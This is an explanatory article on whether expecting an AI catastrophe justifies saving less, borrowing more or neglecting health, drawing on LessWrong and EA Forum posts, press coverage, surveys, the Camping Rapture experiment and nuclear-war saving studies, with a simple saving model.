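# AI doom fatalism and warnings against reckless personal decisions

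## What the debate is about and where it came from

People who think that artificial intelligence (AI) may kill everyone within ten years have to decide whether they should still pay into a pension, look after their health or finish a degree. Saving, exercise and study take money or effort now and bring benefits later, so people who doubt they will live to see those benefits have less reason to bother. People disagree about how much less. In September 2026, the Irish Times column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* raised the pension question for general readers and pointed out that a 10 percent chance of extinction leaves an almost 90 percent chance that humans will still exist in 2030.

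The argument is older than that, and most of it took place on two websites. LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better using probability theory and psychology, and who worried about AI long before the worry was common. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many people write on both.

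### Terms

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will match or exceed humans at most work, and a "short" timeline usually means within about ten years. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Neither term implies that the change will be good or bad. Jonathan Liu, the founder of a startup whose AI agent swiped through a dating app for its users, told the American broadcaster NPR that he hopes superintelligence will bring a utopia in which nobody has to work, but he also acknowledged that it might kill off humanity.

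In NPR's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, the reporter, Kaste, asked Liu for his "p(doom)", half-joking slang for the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. People quote these numbers side by side although they often measure different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several estimates, including one of more than 10 percent for human extinction within the next decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given 10 to 20 percent for extinction, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25 percent for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. Axios adds that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A p(doom) is not much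 use to someone deciding about a pension unless it specifies a definite event and a date.

Doom fatalism means treating an AI catastrophe as inevitable, so that neither preventing it nor preparing for a normal future seems worth the effort. A "normal future" here is one in which a person grows old and money, health and qualifications still matter much as they do now.

### Likely, certain, pointless

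People tend to confuse three beliefs in this debate: that AI catastrophe is likely, that it is certain, and that nothing one does matters. A person can hold the first and reject the other two.

People who think AI doom is very likely can easily forget that it isn't certain. In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong's readers, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, whether shorter timelines had led any of them to stop saving or to work less. One commenter pointed out that someone who sees an 80 percent chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent, "because in that case you have your whole life ahead of you." Nearly all the consequences of a bad decision, such as having no retirement savings, also fall in that 20 percent, because only then does the person live to face them.

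"Nothing I do matters" combines two claims. The first is that the speaker cannot change the odds of catastrophe. Whether that is true depends on how far an action would move the odds, not on how high they are. In a world of eight billion people, someone who thinks extinction is 90 percent likely and could lower that to 89.9 percent would save eight million lives in expectation. Very few people could claim to have that much effect, and most can probably do next to nothing. The second claim is that private choices make no difference either, which does not follow from powerlessness over AI. A nurse with no influence on any AI company will still draw her pension if she reaches retirement, regardless of who prevented the disaster. Her choices would matter even if catastrophe were certain. If it were fixed for ten years from now, a neglected tooth would still hurt and lenders would still expect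 repayment in the meantime.

A person with a high p(doom) may reasonably give up less for later benefits. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will die before 2036, a benefit that arrives only after 2036 is worth half as much to them in expectation. Fatalists mistakenly treat it as worth nothing.

Nate Soares is pessimistic about AI but not fatalistic. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of AI, and he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years above one half. According to InternetUA's *Усі загинуть* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider, Soares has stopped paying into his retirement account but does not regard the catastrophe as inevitable. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose models that could become extremely capable, and he says he is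 doing everything he can to prevent the outcome he expects. A doom fatalist would have given up on prevention as well as on saving for retirement.

### "Death with Dignity"

Much of the later argument goes back to "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", a post published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of both LessWrong and MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard to. The alignment problem is how to get a very capable AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. He argued that people find it hard to work on improving the chance of survival when even doubling it would leave it close to zero, and proposed that they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity".

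Yudkowsky gave "dignity" a technical meaning, measuring it in the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds counts as one "bit". Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 percent, which takes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. Giving people in a desperate position the same credit for a doubling as people in a hopeful one is an ingenious way to keep up morale. But it is a poor guide to how much a given effort is worth, since the hopeful group has added nearly 17 percentage points to humanity's chances and the desperate group only 0.1. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this, because he wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was about 50 percent.

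By this definition, dying with dignity means working to make survival more likely. Yudkowsky asked himself whether the phrase meant accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight, and called the idea ridiculous. A short explainer, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, presents fatalism as the trap he was trying to help people avoid. In its account, people facing a goal that looks out of reach lie in bed depressed, or spend a big technology company's salary on short-term pleasures, instead of doing whatever has the best chance of success.

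Even so, some readers understandably took the post as permission to stop trying. The title suggests a hospice, and the text gives a figure of "0%" without explaining how literally to take it. Yudkowsky also wrote that he was now trying a little less hard, and that he could be kind to himself about it if the world was ending anyway. The April Fools' Day date made things worse, because he closed with a teasing exchange about whether the post was a joke. One commenter answered that, on an emotional level, the slogan amounted to giving up. Another accepted the premise and suggested cancelling cryonics subscriptions (contracts to have one's body frozen in the hope of later revival) and giving civilization the equivalent of hospice care.

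A colleague at MIRI then explained in the comments that the institute had not abandoned its work and that its staff did not agree on one estimate of the risk. Five of MIRI's researchers had answered a survey the year before, and their estimates were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Five answers are too few to represent the institute, but three of them, from perhaps the gloomiest organisation in the field, gave humanity about a one in three chance of avoiding it.

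### Against desperate gambles

Yudkowsky spent a good part of the post on a temptation that looks like the opposite of giving up, which is to act as though a clever but almost certainly doomed scheme for saving the world will work. People justify this by saying that everyone is dead otherwise. He objected that a person who assumes one convenient falsehood will go on to assume more, and the improbabilities multiply. If three assumptions each have a one-in-ten chance of being true, there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plan has anything to do with the real world. He also thought such schemes draw effort from more sober work and tend to do harm, because their inventors dismiss objections with the same "we're all dead anyway". He added that it makes no sense to break one's ethical rules for a plan that will not save anybody. If humanity does survive, he thought, it will be because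 some people kept facing the facts until something unexpected went right, and were in a position to use it.

He was writing about plans to save the world, but the same reasoning applies to personal finances. The fatalist who runs up debts plans only for futures in which nobody collects, just as the desperate gambler plans only for futures in which the scheme works. Both ignore the other outcomes because they are inconvenient to think about.

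In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but he objected to the attitude of "dying with dignity". He noted that the phrase ordinarily refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and that a private definition doesn't remove that association. He borrowed a replacement from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and plays to limit the damage will usually lose. It is better to work out which cards, drawn by the player or not drawn by the opponent, would still allow a win (the "outs") and to play so as to be ready if one of them turns up. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a name that more people could accept.

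He saw that his metaphor could mislead. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive, so playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He also did not think the metaphor justified crazy or violent plans, most of which he considered stupid and unlikely to work. A commenter objected that one of the outs may be that the position is less bad than the player believes, in which case nearly every all-or-nothing play does worse than ordinary sensible play. For personal decisions this looks like the most important out, because a person who has overestimated the danger will still need their savings, health and degree.

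Another reply on LessWrong argued against spending the last ten years with family and friends and letting everything else go. Its author reasoned that most goals require much the same groundwork, such as gathering resources and building abilities, so good plans for a world that is probably doomed look a lot like good plans for a hopeful one. That is persuasive for a young researcher but less so for someone who simply wants more time with their children.

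### "A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom"

In the two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, several AI laboratories published impressive new results, and people on LessWrong called for alarms to be raised and decided to change careers. Ruby's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) tried to slow them down. Ruby agreed with much of Yudkowsky's pessimism but told readers that there was no consensus about p(doom) and that they should work out their own expectations before reacting to anybody else's. The guide advised them to find a way to live with the belief while staying in touch with reality, to be gentle with themselves, and to accept that they might not be able to contribute yet. It also warned them about the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each take a step that affects everyone, the person who most overrates it is likely to take it.

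The advice most relevant to private life was to avoid rash action and to be cautious about urging it on others. Ruby reasoned that even the people with the shortest timelines measured them in years, not weeks, so taking a few months to think would do little harm. That is a good reason not to quit a job suddenly, but it doesn't help people decide whether to keep paying into a pension, a choice they face with every pay cheque.

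The comments show how badly readers needed the warning. One commenter wrote that he lacked the expertise to judge the technical arguments, but got the impression from LessWrong that he should quit his job and take out loans for an advanced degree in machine learning. Another commenter on the same post agreed about quitting, but so that he could "enjoy the sunshine while you still can". Several others told the first man that grants were available for people who wanted to retrain, that useful work did not require such a degree, and that the apparent majority view on a forum was a weak reason to borrow money. One added that Yudkowsky was an outlier even among AI safety specialists close to the rationalists, and that whether the probability of doom is nearer 10 percent or 90 percent matters a good deal when choosing a career. Later writers, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gave practical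 advice at greater length.

### Autumn 2026

For four years the debate stayed mostly among people who already knew its vocabulary. It reached a much wider public on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon with his own estimate of more than 10 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's warning with Jan Leike's similar resignation post at OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and attributed much of the difference to existing public anger about data centers. He also noted that beliefs can spread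 because people keep encountering them, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right. On 18 September Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Ten days later Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, described for CNN a mother who stopped in the street when she read the warnings on her phone after dropping her children at school. On 9 October Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Coxon had tried to pre-empt that charge by insisting that his warning was not a marketing stunt. By 27 October the business press was covering the effect on retirement savings, with Fortune publishing Gioino's (2026) *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added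 to his 401(k) in a decade*.

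## What people have done because they expect AI catastrophe

### Choices people have described themselves

Soares is the best-documented case because he described his finances himself. Gioino reports that he told a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he still has a 401(k), a tax-advantaged retirement account, from his time as an engineer at Google, but has paid nothing into it for a decade. Soares left Google in 2014, and American workers generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan, so those payments would have ended whatever he thought about AI. He could have saved in another account, but he says he doesn't. His ten-year estimate dates from 2026, so it is less clear what he expected when he stopped.

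Soares has not given up on much else. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. On the podcast he brought up C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age", in which Lewis argued that people should be playing tennis when the bomb came, instead of cowering. Soares would rather they were lobbying their governments for treaties. When Coxon contacted him a day or two before resigning from Anthropic, Soares advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting. Soares now says he is glad that Coxon ignored the advice.

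Some students have left university. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later told Forbes, in an interview quoted in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, that she had worried she "might not be alive to graduate" because of artificial general intelligence. She left in 2024 and now writes for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to *No Fate But What We Make*, a personal blog post summarising the Forbes article. The post also mentions Adam Kaufman, who gave up physics and computer science at Harvard to work full-time at Redwood Research on preventing deceptive AI behaviour.

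The blogger calls this a "rare dropout wave" but names only two people, and both went to work on AI safety. Someone who thinks the next few years will decide everything has a good reason to start work early, even if they expect to live until graduation. Many students were also dropping out to join AI startups, so leaving a famous university is weak evidence of despair. If Blair and Kaufman are wrong about AI, they will have lost a degree but gained several years of work experience.

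People can also stop saving out of optimism. Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that nobody should worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years, because "it won't matter". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want, even without savings. Musk is the richest man in the world and would risk nothing by following his own advice, but his listeners might. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55 percent of American adults had an emergency fund that would cover three months of expenses. Most people with little savings have never thought about p(doom), so low savings are weak evidence of what someone believes about AI.

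### Stories about other people

A member of London's effective altruism community recalled talking to an AI alignment researcher at a party in the summer of 2022. The researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The story may well be true, but it is one employee's description of his colleagues' private finances, and the writer warned that his memory was only so-so. He didn't name the organisation or give its size. Staff on the minimum pension were also still saving something. Several commenters said they were still paying into their own pensions, while one, after seeing Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, regretted every dollar they had put into theirs.

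The claim that AI researchers have taken up smoking has even weaker support. On 11 October 2026, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told CBS's *Face the Nation* that "so many AI researchers have started smoking" to show each other how firmly they believe AI will cure cancer. The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, replied that this made no sense. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking*, pointed out that Sankar cited no evidence. The technology blogger Gruber (2026), in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, said he hoped the story was true but acknowledged that Sankar named nobody.

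Sankar made his claim while arguing that a "mass psychosis" had taken hold of Silicon Valley, and in the same interview he called effective altruism a "millenarian doomsday cult". The closest support for his claim is a remark by Avi Schiffmann, who runs the AI wearables startup Friend. Schiffmann told Business Insider that by the time a smoker gets lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that". He may have been joking, and Business Insider also reported that founders smoke partly to help with networking. Even if he was serious, somebody who smokes because a cure is coming expects to be alive to receive it, so the story is about reckless optimism and doesn't belong with the evidence on doom.

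### What people report on the forums

The most detailed accounts come from people who answered a 2022 question on LessWrong, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* One had reduced their 401(k) contributions because they could not withdraw the money for almost four decades, and had moved more into investments they could use sooner. A programmer who had once made great sacrifices to retire early was now spending more. Another commenter wrote that retirement planning was pointless because everyone would be dead soon. Somebody else suggested taking out a mortgage or other loan in the hope that a friendly superintelligence would make the debt disappear, but did not claim to have tried it.

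One person's account shows how unevenly a belief like this can affect behaviour. The commenter ground their teeth at night and had already begun to wear down the enamel. A mouth guard was uncomfortable, and short timelines tipped the decision against getting one. They had also stopped worrying about dying from Covid or in a car crash, and no longer thought it worth being a "health nut". Yet they still avoided eating too much junk food, because it made them feel bad straight away, and they were still working towards early retirement, because a nest egg made them less anxious. Their timelines seem to have settled the choices that were already close, and mostly in favour of whatever was more comfortable. (Another user recommended a type of guard that needs wearing only once every week or two.)

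Many of the other changes were not reckless. People asked out their crushes, travelled, or gave more to charity. One person had got back together with a partner of about ten years. A self-described recluse who feared dying before forty was thinking of leaving their parents' house. When someone later noted that time had passed and suggested they consider actually trying, the recluse replied that they were staying on a friend's organic farm and felt healthier. Another person, newly uninhibited, had tried cannabis and alcohol and was "really enjoying the moment".

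Others changed their work, or changed very little. A particle physicist was moving into alignment research, partly from altruism and partly because they did not want to die. A young doctor in India thought he would more likely than not be dead by his forties, but he still planned to save, emigrate, marry and have children. He reasoned that AGI would either fix everything or kill everyone, so his own money would matter only if AGI arrived slowly. He planned for that case even though he considered it less likely. On the EA Forum, someone whose timelines had shortened by about twenty years within a few months compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. They were still saving for retirement, but spent more freely and gave more parties.

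These threads are good evidence that some people make such choices and of how they explain them. They can't show how common the choices are, since people with a story to tell are more likely to answer and nobody checks what they write. Answers can also depend on how the question is phrased. The 2022 question was about any change at all, and it drew dozens of comments. When Annapurna asked in November 2026 who had stopped saving, neither of the first two people to reply said they had. One was trying to be more careful with money because they expected strange times even if things went well. The other argued that people who fear a "permanent underclass", left behind once AI does most of the work, have a reason to stay out of it and not to cut their savings.

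### Surveys

Amy S (2026), in *do rationalists care about their health?*, tried to test the suspicion that people who expect AI to kill them within a decade have decided that longevity is not worth the effort. She had wondered about this while staying at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue where the rationalist community holds its conferences, after noticing the sugary snacks and hearing a rumour that many rationalists were addicted to nicotine. She sent a questionnaire through Lighthaven's internal chat and on Twitter, and got 29 answers before she had to publish that night to keep her place on a writing residency.

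Twelve of the 29 rated themselves at least 5 out of 7 as rationalists. People who identified more strongly as rationalists also reported putting more effort into living longer, the opposite of what she had suspected. The rank correlation was 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match, and the p-value was 0.04. Four people used nicotine and six took prescription stimulants, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

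A p-value of 0.04 means that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in 25. But Amy S described it as the one correlation that held up, so she had evidently looked at others. If she had tested five unrelated pairs of answers, she would have had about a 23 percent chance of getting at least one "significant" result by luck. She also published no answers about p(doom), so the survey can't be used to connect people's health habits to their expectations about AI. She conceded that she had learned little about her hypothesis from it.

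Larger surveys have asked about jobs instead of extinction. The Boston Fed paper *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* uses survey responses from a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. Between the two surveys, the share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 to 21 percent. After adjusting for income, age and other differences, the paper reports that workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less of their earnings.

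That is surprising, because people who fear losing their income usually have a reason to save more while they still can. The researchers suggest that the worried workers may already have been short of money. Prices also mattered a good deal. Among workers who could afford less than the year before, 35 percent expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of the others. The survey measured intentions rather than actual savings, but it is a reason to be careful about attributing falling savings to fear of an AI catastrophe. Workers who worry about AI and cut their pension contributions may have no opinion on whether it will kill them.

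A poll of 2,032 Americans for the insurer Thrivent in June 2026 has the same limitation. InvestmentNews' *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds* (2026) reports that 63 percent of Generation Z respondents expected AI to hurt their retirement by reducing the number of jobs, compared with 49 percent of baby boomers. These people feared they would be unable to afford retirement, which is different from doubting that they would live to see it.

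### The followers of Harold Camping

A religious group provides better evidence of how expecting the end of the world affects financial choices. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, taught that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth for five months before it was destroyed. Money would be worthless to both groups after 21 May. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) recognized in *The Economics of Faith* that this made the belief measurable.

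On 8 and 15 May the researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda and offered members of his Family Radio network a choice between $5 now and a larger sum in four weeks. For comparison, they made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect a Judgment Day but do not claim to know when it will come. Each participant looked at a picture of fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball. If the participant had circled the amount on it, they paid that amount by post-dated cheque; otherwise they paid $5 immediately.

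Under this procedure, people do best by answering honestly, because the circles don't affect which ball comes out. A person who secretly wanted the later $100 but refused to circle it would lose the $100. Someone willing to wait for anything above $5 would get $79 on average when the choice counted.

The final sample was 23 Family Radio members and 29 Adventists. The median Adventist wanted $7 in four weeks to give up $5 now, a normal level of impatience for such experiments. One Family Radio member wanted $200, and the rest wanted $500 or refused even that.

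The researchers used these answers to estimate how strongly people believed. A person is indifferent between the two payments when $5 equals the later sum multiplied by the probability that ordinary life continues and by a factor for ordinary impatience. The Adventists' answers put that factor at 5/7, or about 0.71. For someone who wants $500 later, the probability that life continues is therefore 5 ÷ (0.71 × 500), or about 1.4 percent, so they must have been at least 98.6 percent sure of the Rapture. The researchers also gave some participants a 6 percent chance that their choice would count and others a 50 percent chance, to test whether belief weakened when the expected cost of acting on it rose. They detected no difference.

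Camping's followers evidently believed what they said, at least enough to act on it when $5 was at stake. Refusing a cheque is much less drastic than spending all one's savings, but journalists had reported that believers were spending down their savings and closing their businesses, and several participants told the researchers they were doing similar things. The sample was small, and about half of those who read the consent form declined to take part. Some members of both congregations thought the experiment resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath, so the researchers suspect they missed the strictest believers.

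Very few people who worry about AI are in the same position. Camping's followers had a date less than two weeks away and were practically certain of it. The researchers calculate that a person with no impatience or aversion to risk would need at least $10 later to give up $5 now if they gave the prophecy a 50 percent chance, and $25 if they gave it 80 percent. By the same calculation, someone who gave it a 10 percent chance, similar to the lower estimates for AI, would accept about $5.56. A person who sincerely believes the risk is 10 percent should therefore behave almost exactly like everyone else, and if they have stopped saving altogether, that belief can't be the whole reason.

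### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer parallel to AI, because most people who feared it thought it possible rather than certain and had no date in mind. Young analysts at RAND, the American defence think tank, reportedly ignored its pension plan, but the economist Joel Slemrod looked for an effect on whole populations, starting with the saving rate in the United States after the Second World War. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1986) added measures of how threatened the public felt to a standard equation for predicting saving. Slemrod reasoned that people who expect a shorter future are less willing to put off spending.

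An earlier version of the work, Slemrod's *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), had already found a large and statistically significant effect, but Slemrod did not regard his tests as conclusive. He was right to be cautious, because a single country has only one post-war history, and inflation, taxes and the age of the population may have changed along with the fear of war.

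Comparing countries avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) studied nineteen members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1981 and 1984. After allowing for other influences, he estimated that the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percent higher.

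A drop of 4.1 points in the national saving rate is implausibly large if only the people who changed their minds saved less. If ten in every hundred people came to expect a world war and the other ninety carried on as before, those ten would each have to cut their saving by about 41 percent of their income, and hardly anybody saves that much. Either the fear also affected many people who did not call war likely, or the fearful countries differed from the others in ways that Slemrod's controls missed. It is difficult to tell which with only nineteen countries.

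The most useful of these studies, Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, compared individuals using telephone surveys of the public from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing on their savings. Their saving had also worsened, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, so it is harder to explain by the fearful being poorer or more pessimistic in general. It is still a correlation between survey answers, and an unmeasured trait could cause both the fear and the lower saving. But it suggests that ordinary people who don't estimate p(doom) or discuss it on forums may save less when they think the world could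 end.

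## Whether short timelines justify saving less, borrowing more or neglecting health

### Planning for the future in which money matters

In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, wrote that AI could cause serious changes within two to five years. He was still saving for retirement, booking dance gigs a year ahead and raising his children for a world much like the recent past. He reasoned that if AI becomes extremely capable, most people will probably end up either rich or dead, and how they saved will hardly matter. He expected his own decisions to matter most if AI turns out to be "not that big a deal", perhaps only as transformative as the internet.

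From this, people can work out which future to prepare for, but not how much to give up for it, and Kaufman later changed his plans. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, his update for 2026, he wrote that the chance of a basically normal world was getting "pretty small". He and his wife Julia had donated 81 percent of their 2025 income, partly out of savings, and he now thought they should stop paying into their retirement accounts to donate more. He had also checked that they could afford to be wrong. After paying off their house, they would have about $1 million, and that plus rent from their tenants would bring in roughly $100,000 a year before tax. Someone with no savings who stopped saving for retirement would be taking a far bigger risk.

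### How much to save

In the EA Forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) proposed that people save X percent of what they would otherwise have saved, where X percent is their estimated probability that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire. A person who normally saves $10,000 a year and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of transformative AI before retirement would save $5,000.

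A small model can test the rule. It is only an illustration, and it leaves out interest, children and most of what makes real retirement planning difficult. A person has a fixed sum to divide between working life (c1) and old age (c2). With probability p the future is normal and they need the money they saved. Otherwise AI arrives and money is useless. They choose the split that maximises

u(c1) + p·u(c2)

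where u is the benefit they get from spending. If u is logarithmic, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone who spends half as much. The best split makes the last dollar equally valuable in both periods, so 1/c1 = p/c2, and the share saved is p/(1+p). When p is 1 the person saves half. When p is 0.5 they save a third, which is 67 percent of the normal amount and well above Denkenberger's 50 percent.

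The result depends on how badly people want to avoid a poor old age. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic benefit. When it is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who spends half as much, and c2/c1 becomes the square root of p.

| Chance of a normal future | Denkenberger's rule | Model, risk aversion 1 | Model, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
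| 90% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 62% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 48% |

The percentages in the last three columns are shares of normal saving. They stay high because halving savings also halves what the person lives on in old age, and each lost dollar hurts more than the one before. Spreading spending over a lifetime for this reason is called consumption smoothing. Denkenberger suspected this because his first calculations suggested saving somewhat more than his rule did.

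A state pension brings the answer closer to his rule. Suppose the person earns 100 while working and will receive a pension of 20 in a normal old age. If benefit is logarithmic, they would ordinarily save 40, and at p = 0.5 they would save half that, 20. The pension already protects them from the worst poverty, so they can take more risk with the rest. The rule may therefore suit someone with a decent guaranteed pension better than someone who will have only their savings.

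### If AI makes everyone rich, or only some people

An extra dollar of savings would be worth almost nothing if AI brought either universal wealth or extinction, but the two prospects have different implications for spending now. Denkenberger pointed out that if AI is likely to go well, most things on a bucket list will become easier and cheaper later, so there is less reason to hurry. Someone who expects extinction has more reason to take a trip to Italy while they can.

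For Musk's prediction that nobody will need retirement savings to come true, people would need a claim on what the machines produce, as well as high output. Schrager, who counts herself an AI optimist, replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that not even AI can suspend the basic laws of economics. Governments may or may not tax the new wealth and share it out. In the model, p should therefore be the chance that savings still matter, which is higher than the chance that AI does not arrive.

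Saving looks most attractive if AI makes human work worthless but leaves property rights intact. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance of a normal future, a 30 percent chance of one that rewards only owners of capital, and a 20 percent chance that money is useless. If the benefit they get from spending grows logarithmically, they should save 89 percent of the normal amount. The return on savings doesn't change this result under this assumption, because a higher return makes each saved dollar go further but also means the person needs fewer of them, and the two effects cancel. If AI also takes their job ten years before they planned to retire, they may need to save more than normal.

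Some people on LessWrong go much further and argue that money invested before an AI boom could eventually buy fractions of galaxies. One writer there answered that this requires a peculiar balance of power, in which the rich are strong enough to shut billions of people out of the future permanently but unable to dispossess small shareholders. The argument seems a poor reason for a family to give up a holiday in order to invest more.

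### Stopping now and starting again later

People in this debate usually cite the RAND analysts who ignored their pension plan as a warning. Forum users attribute the story to the physicist Richard Feynman. In the comments on Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asked what harm the analysts had suffered. Nobody says they ended up destitute. They were clever people in office jobs who could keep earning into old age, and they could start saving again once a decade or two had passed without a nuclear war. They would then have been investing at the start of a long rise in American share prices.

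Gwern thought the same would hold for AI, because five or ten years should settle many of the current predictions. This is an argument from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. It is persuasive because nobody has to decide at 30 on every retirement contribution they will make until 65.

Delaying saving does leave a person with less at retirement, though. Someone who invests $10,000 at the end of each year for 35 years at 5 percent above inflation ends up with about $903,000. If they skip the first five years, they end up with about $664,000, or 26 percent less. They have an extra $50,000 to spend when they are young, but $239,000 less at retirement. To catch up, they would have to save about $13,600 a year for the remaining 30 years. Skipping the first ten years would leave them with 47 percent less.

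Many people could live with a 26 percent smaller retirement fund, so a short pause is not the disaster that the warnings sometimes suggest. But Gwern's reassurance depends on the analysts' ability to earn well later, and AI threatens office work in particular. The RAND analysts feared a war that would kill them or leave their careers alone. Someone who stops saving because of AI may discover in ten years that the world has survived and their profession has not. Share prices may also have risen before they start again, in which case they will have missed part of the boom that was supposed to rescue them. (Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said in the same discussion that he expected to need his money within three years.)

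### Which account to use

Some people keep saving but avoid retirement accounts, because they doubt they will reach 59½, the age at which Americans can generally withdraw without a penalty. Kaufman thought this was often a mistake. US law protects much of the money in these accounts from bankruptcy, means tests often exclude it, and savers can withdraw it sooner than they think.

He compared three ways of investing $100,000 of pay for a worker who owes 24 percent tax on income and 15 percent on capital gains. With a traditional 401(k), the worker invests the full amount and pays tax later. In his example, the money doubles to $200,000 before the worker moves it into a Roth IRA (an individual retirement account) and pays $48,000 in tax on the transfer. The remaining $152,000 can be withdrawn without a penalty after five years, during which the account grows by another 30 percent. With a Roth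 401(k) or an ordinary taxable account, the worker pays the 24 percent first and invests $76,000. All three options produce $197,600 before any further tax.

| Route | Left after taking $152,000 in cash early | Total cash if emptied early | Total cash if emptied after 59½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional 401(k), converted | $45,600 | $182,100 | $197,600 |
| Taxable account | $30,100 | $179,400 | $179,400 |
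| Roth 401(k) | $6,400 | $156,300 | $197,600 |

The last column assumes the same growth as the others. Kaufman calculated that only $19,000 would remain in the taxable account, because he applied the 15 percent tax to the whole sale instead of just the profit. He concluded that the Roth account was only slightly worse for someone who needs the money early. With the tax corrected, the gap is about $24,000. With these numbers, a Roth account beats a taxable one only for a worker who is at least 56 percent likely to leave the money alone until 59½, excluding futures in which they never use it. The traditional account beats the taxable one in both cases.

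Kaufman wrote that savers could withdraw Roth gains tax-free after five years through a series of "substantially equal periodic payments". A 41-year-old commenter who expected an explosion in AI capabilities well before turning 59½ called the choice of a Roth account as the example "catastrophically wrong". The commenter objected that these payments avoid the 10 percent penalty but not the income tax, and that they spread the withdrawals over a whole expected lifetime. Internal Revenue Service rules for 2026 support the objection. Savers can withdraw their contributions to a Roth IRA at any time without tax or penalty, but they normally owe income tax on gains withdrawn before age 59½.

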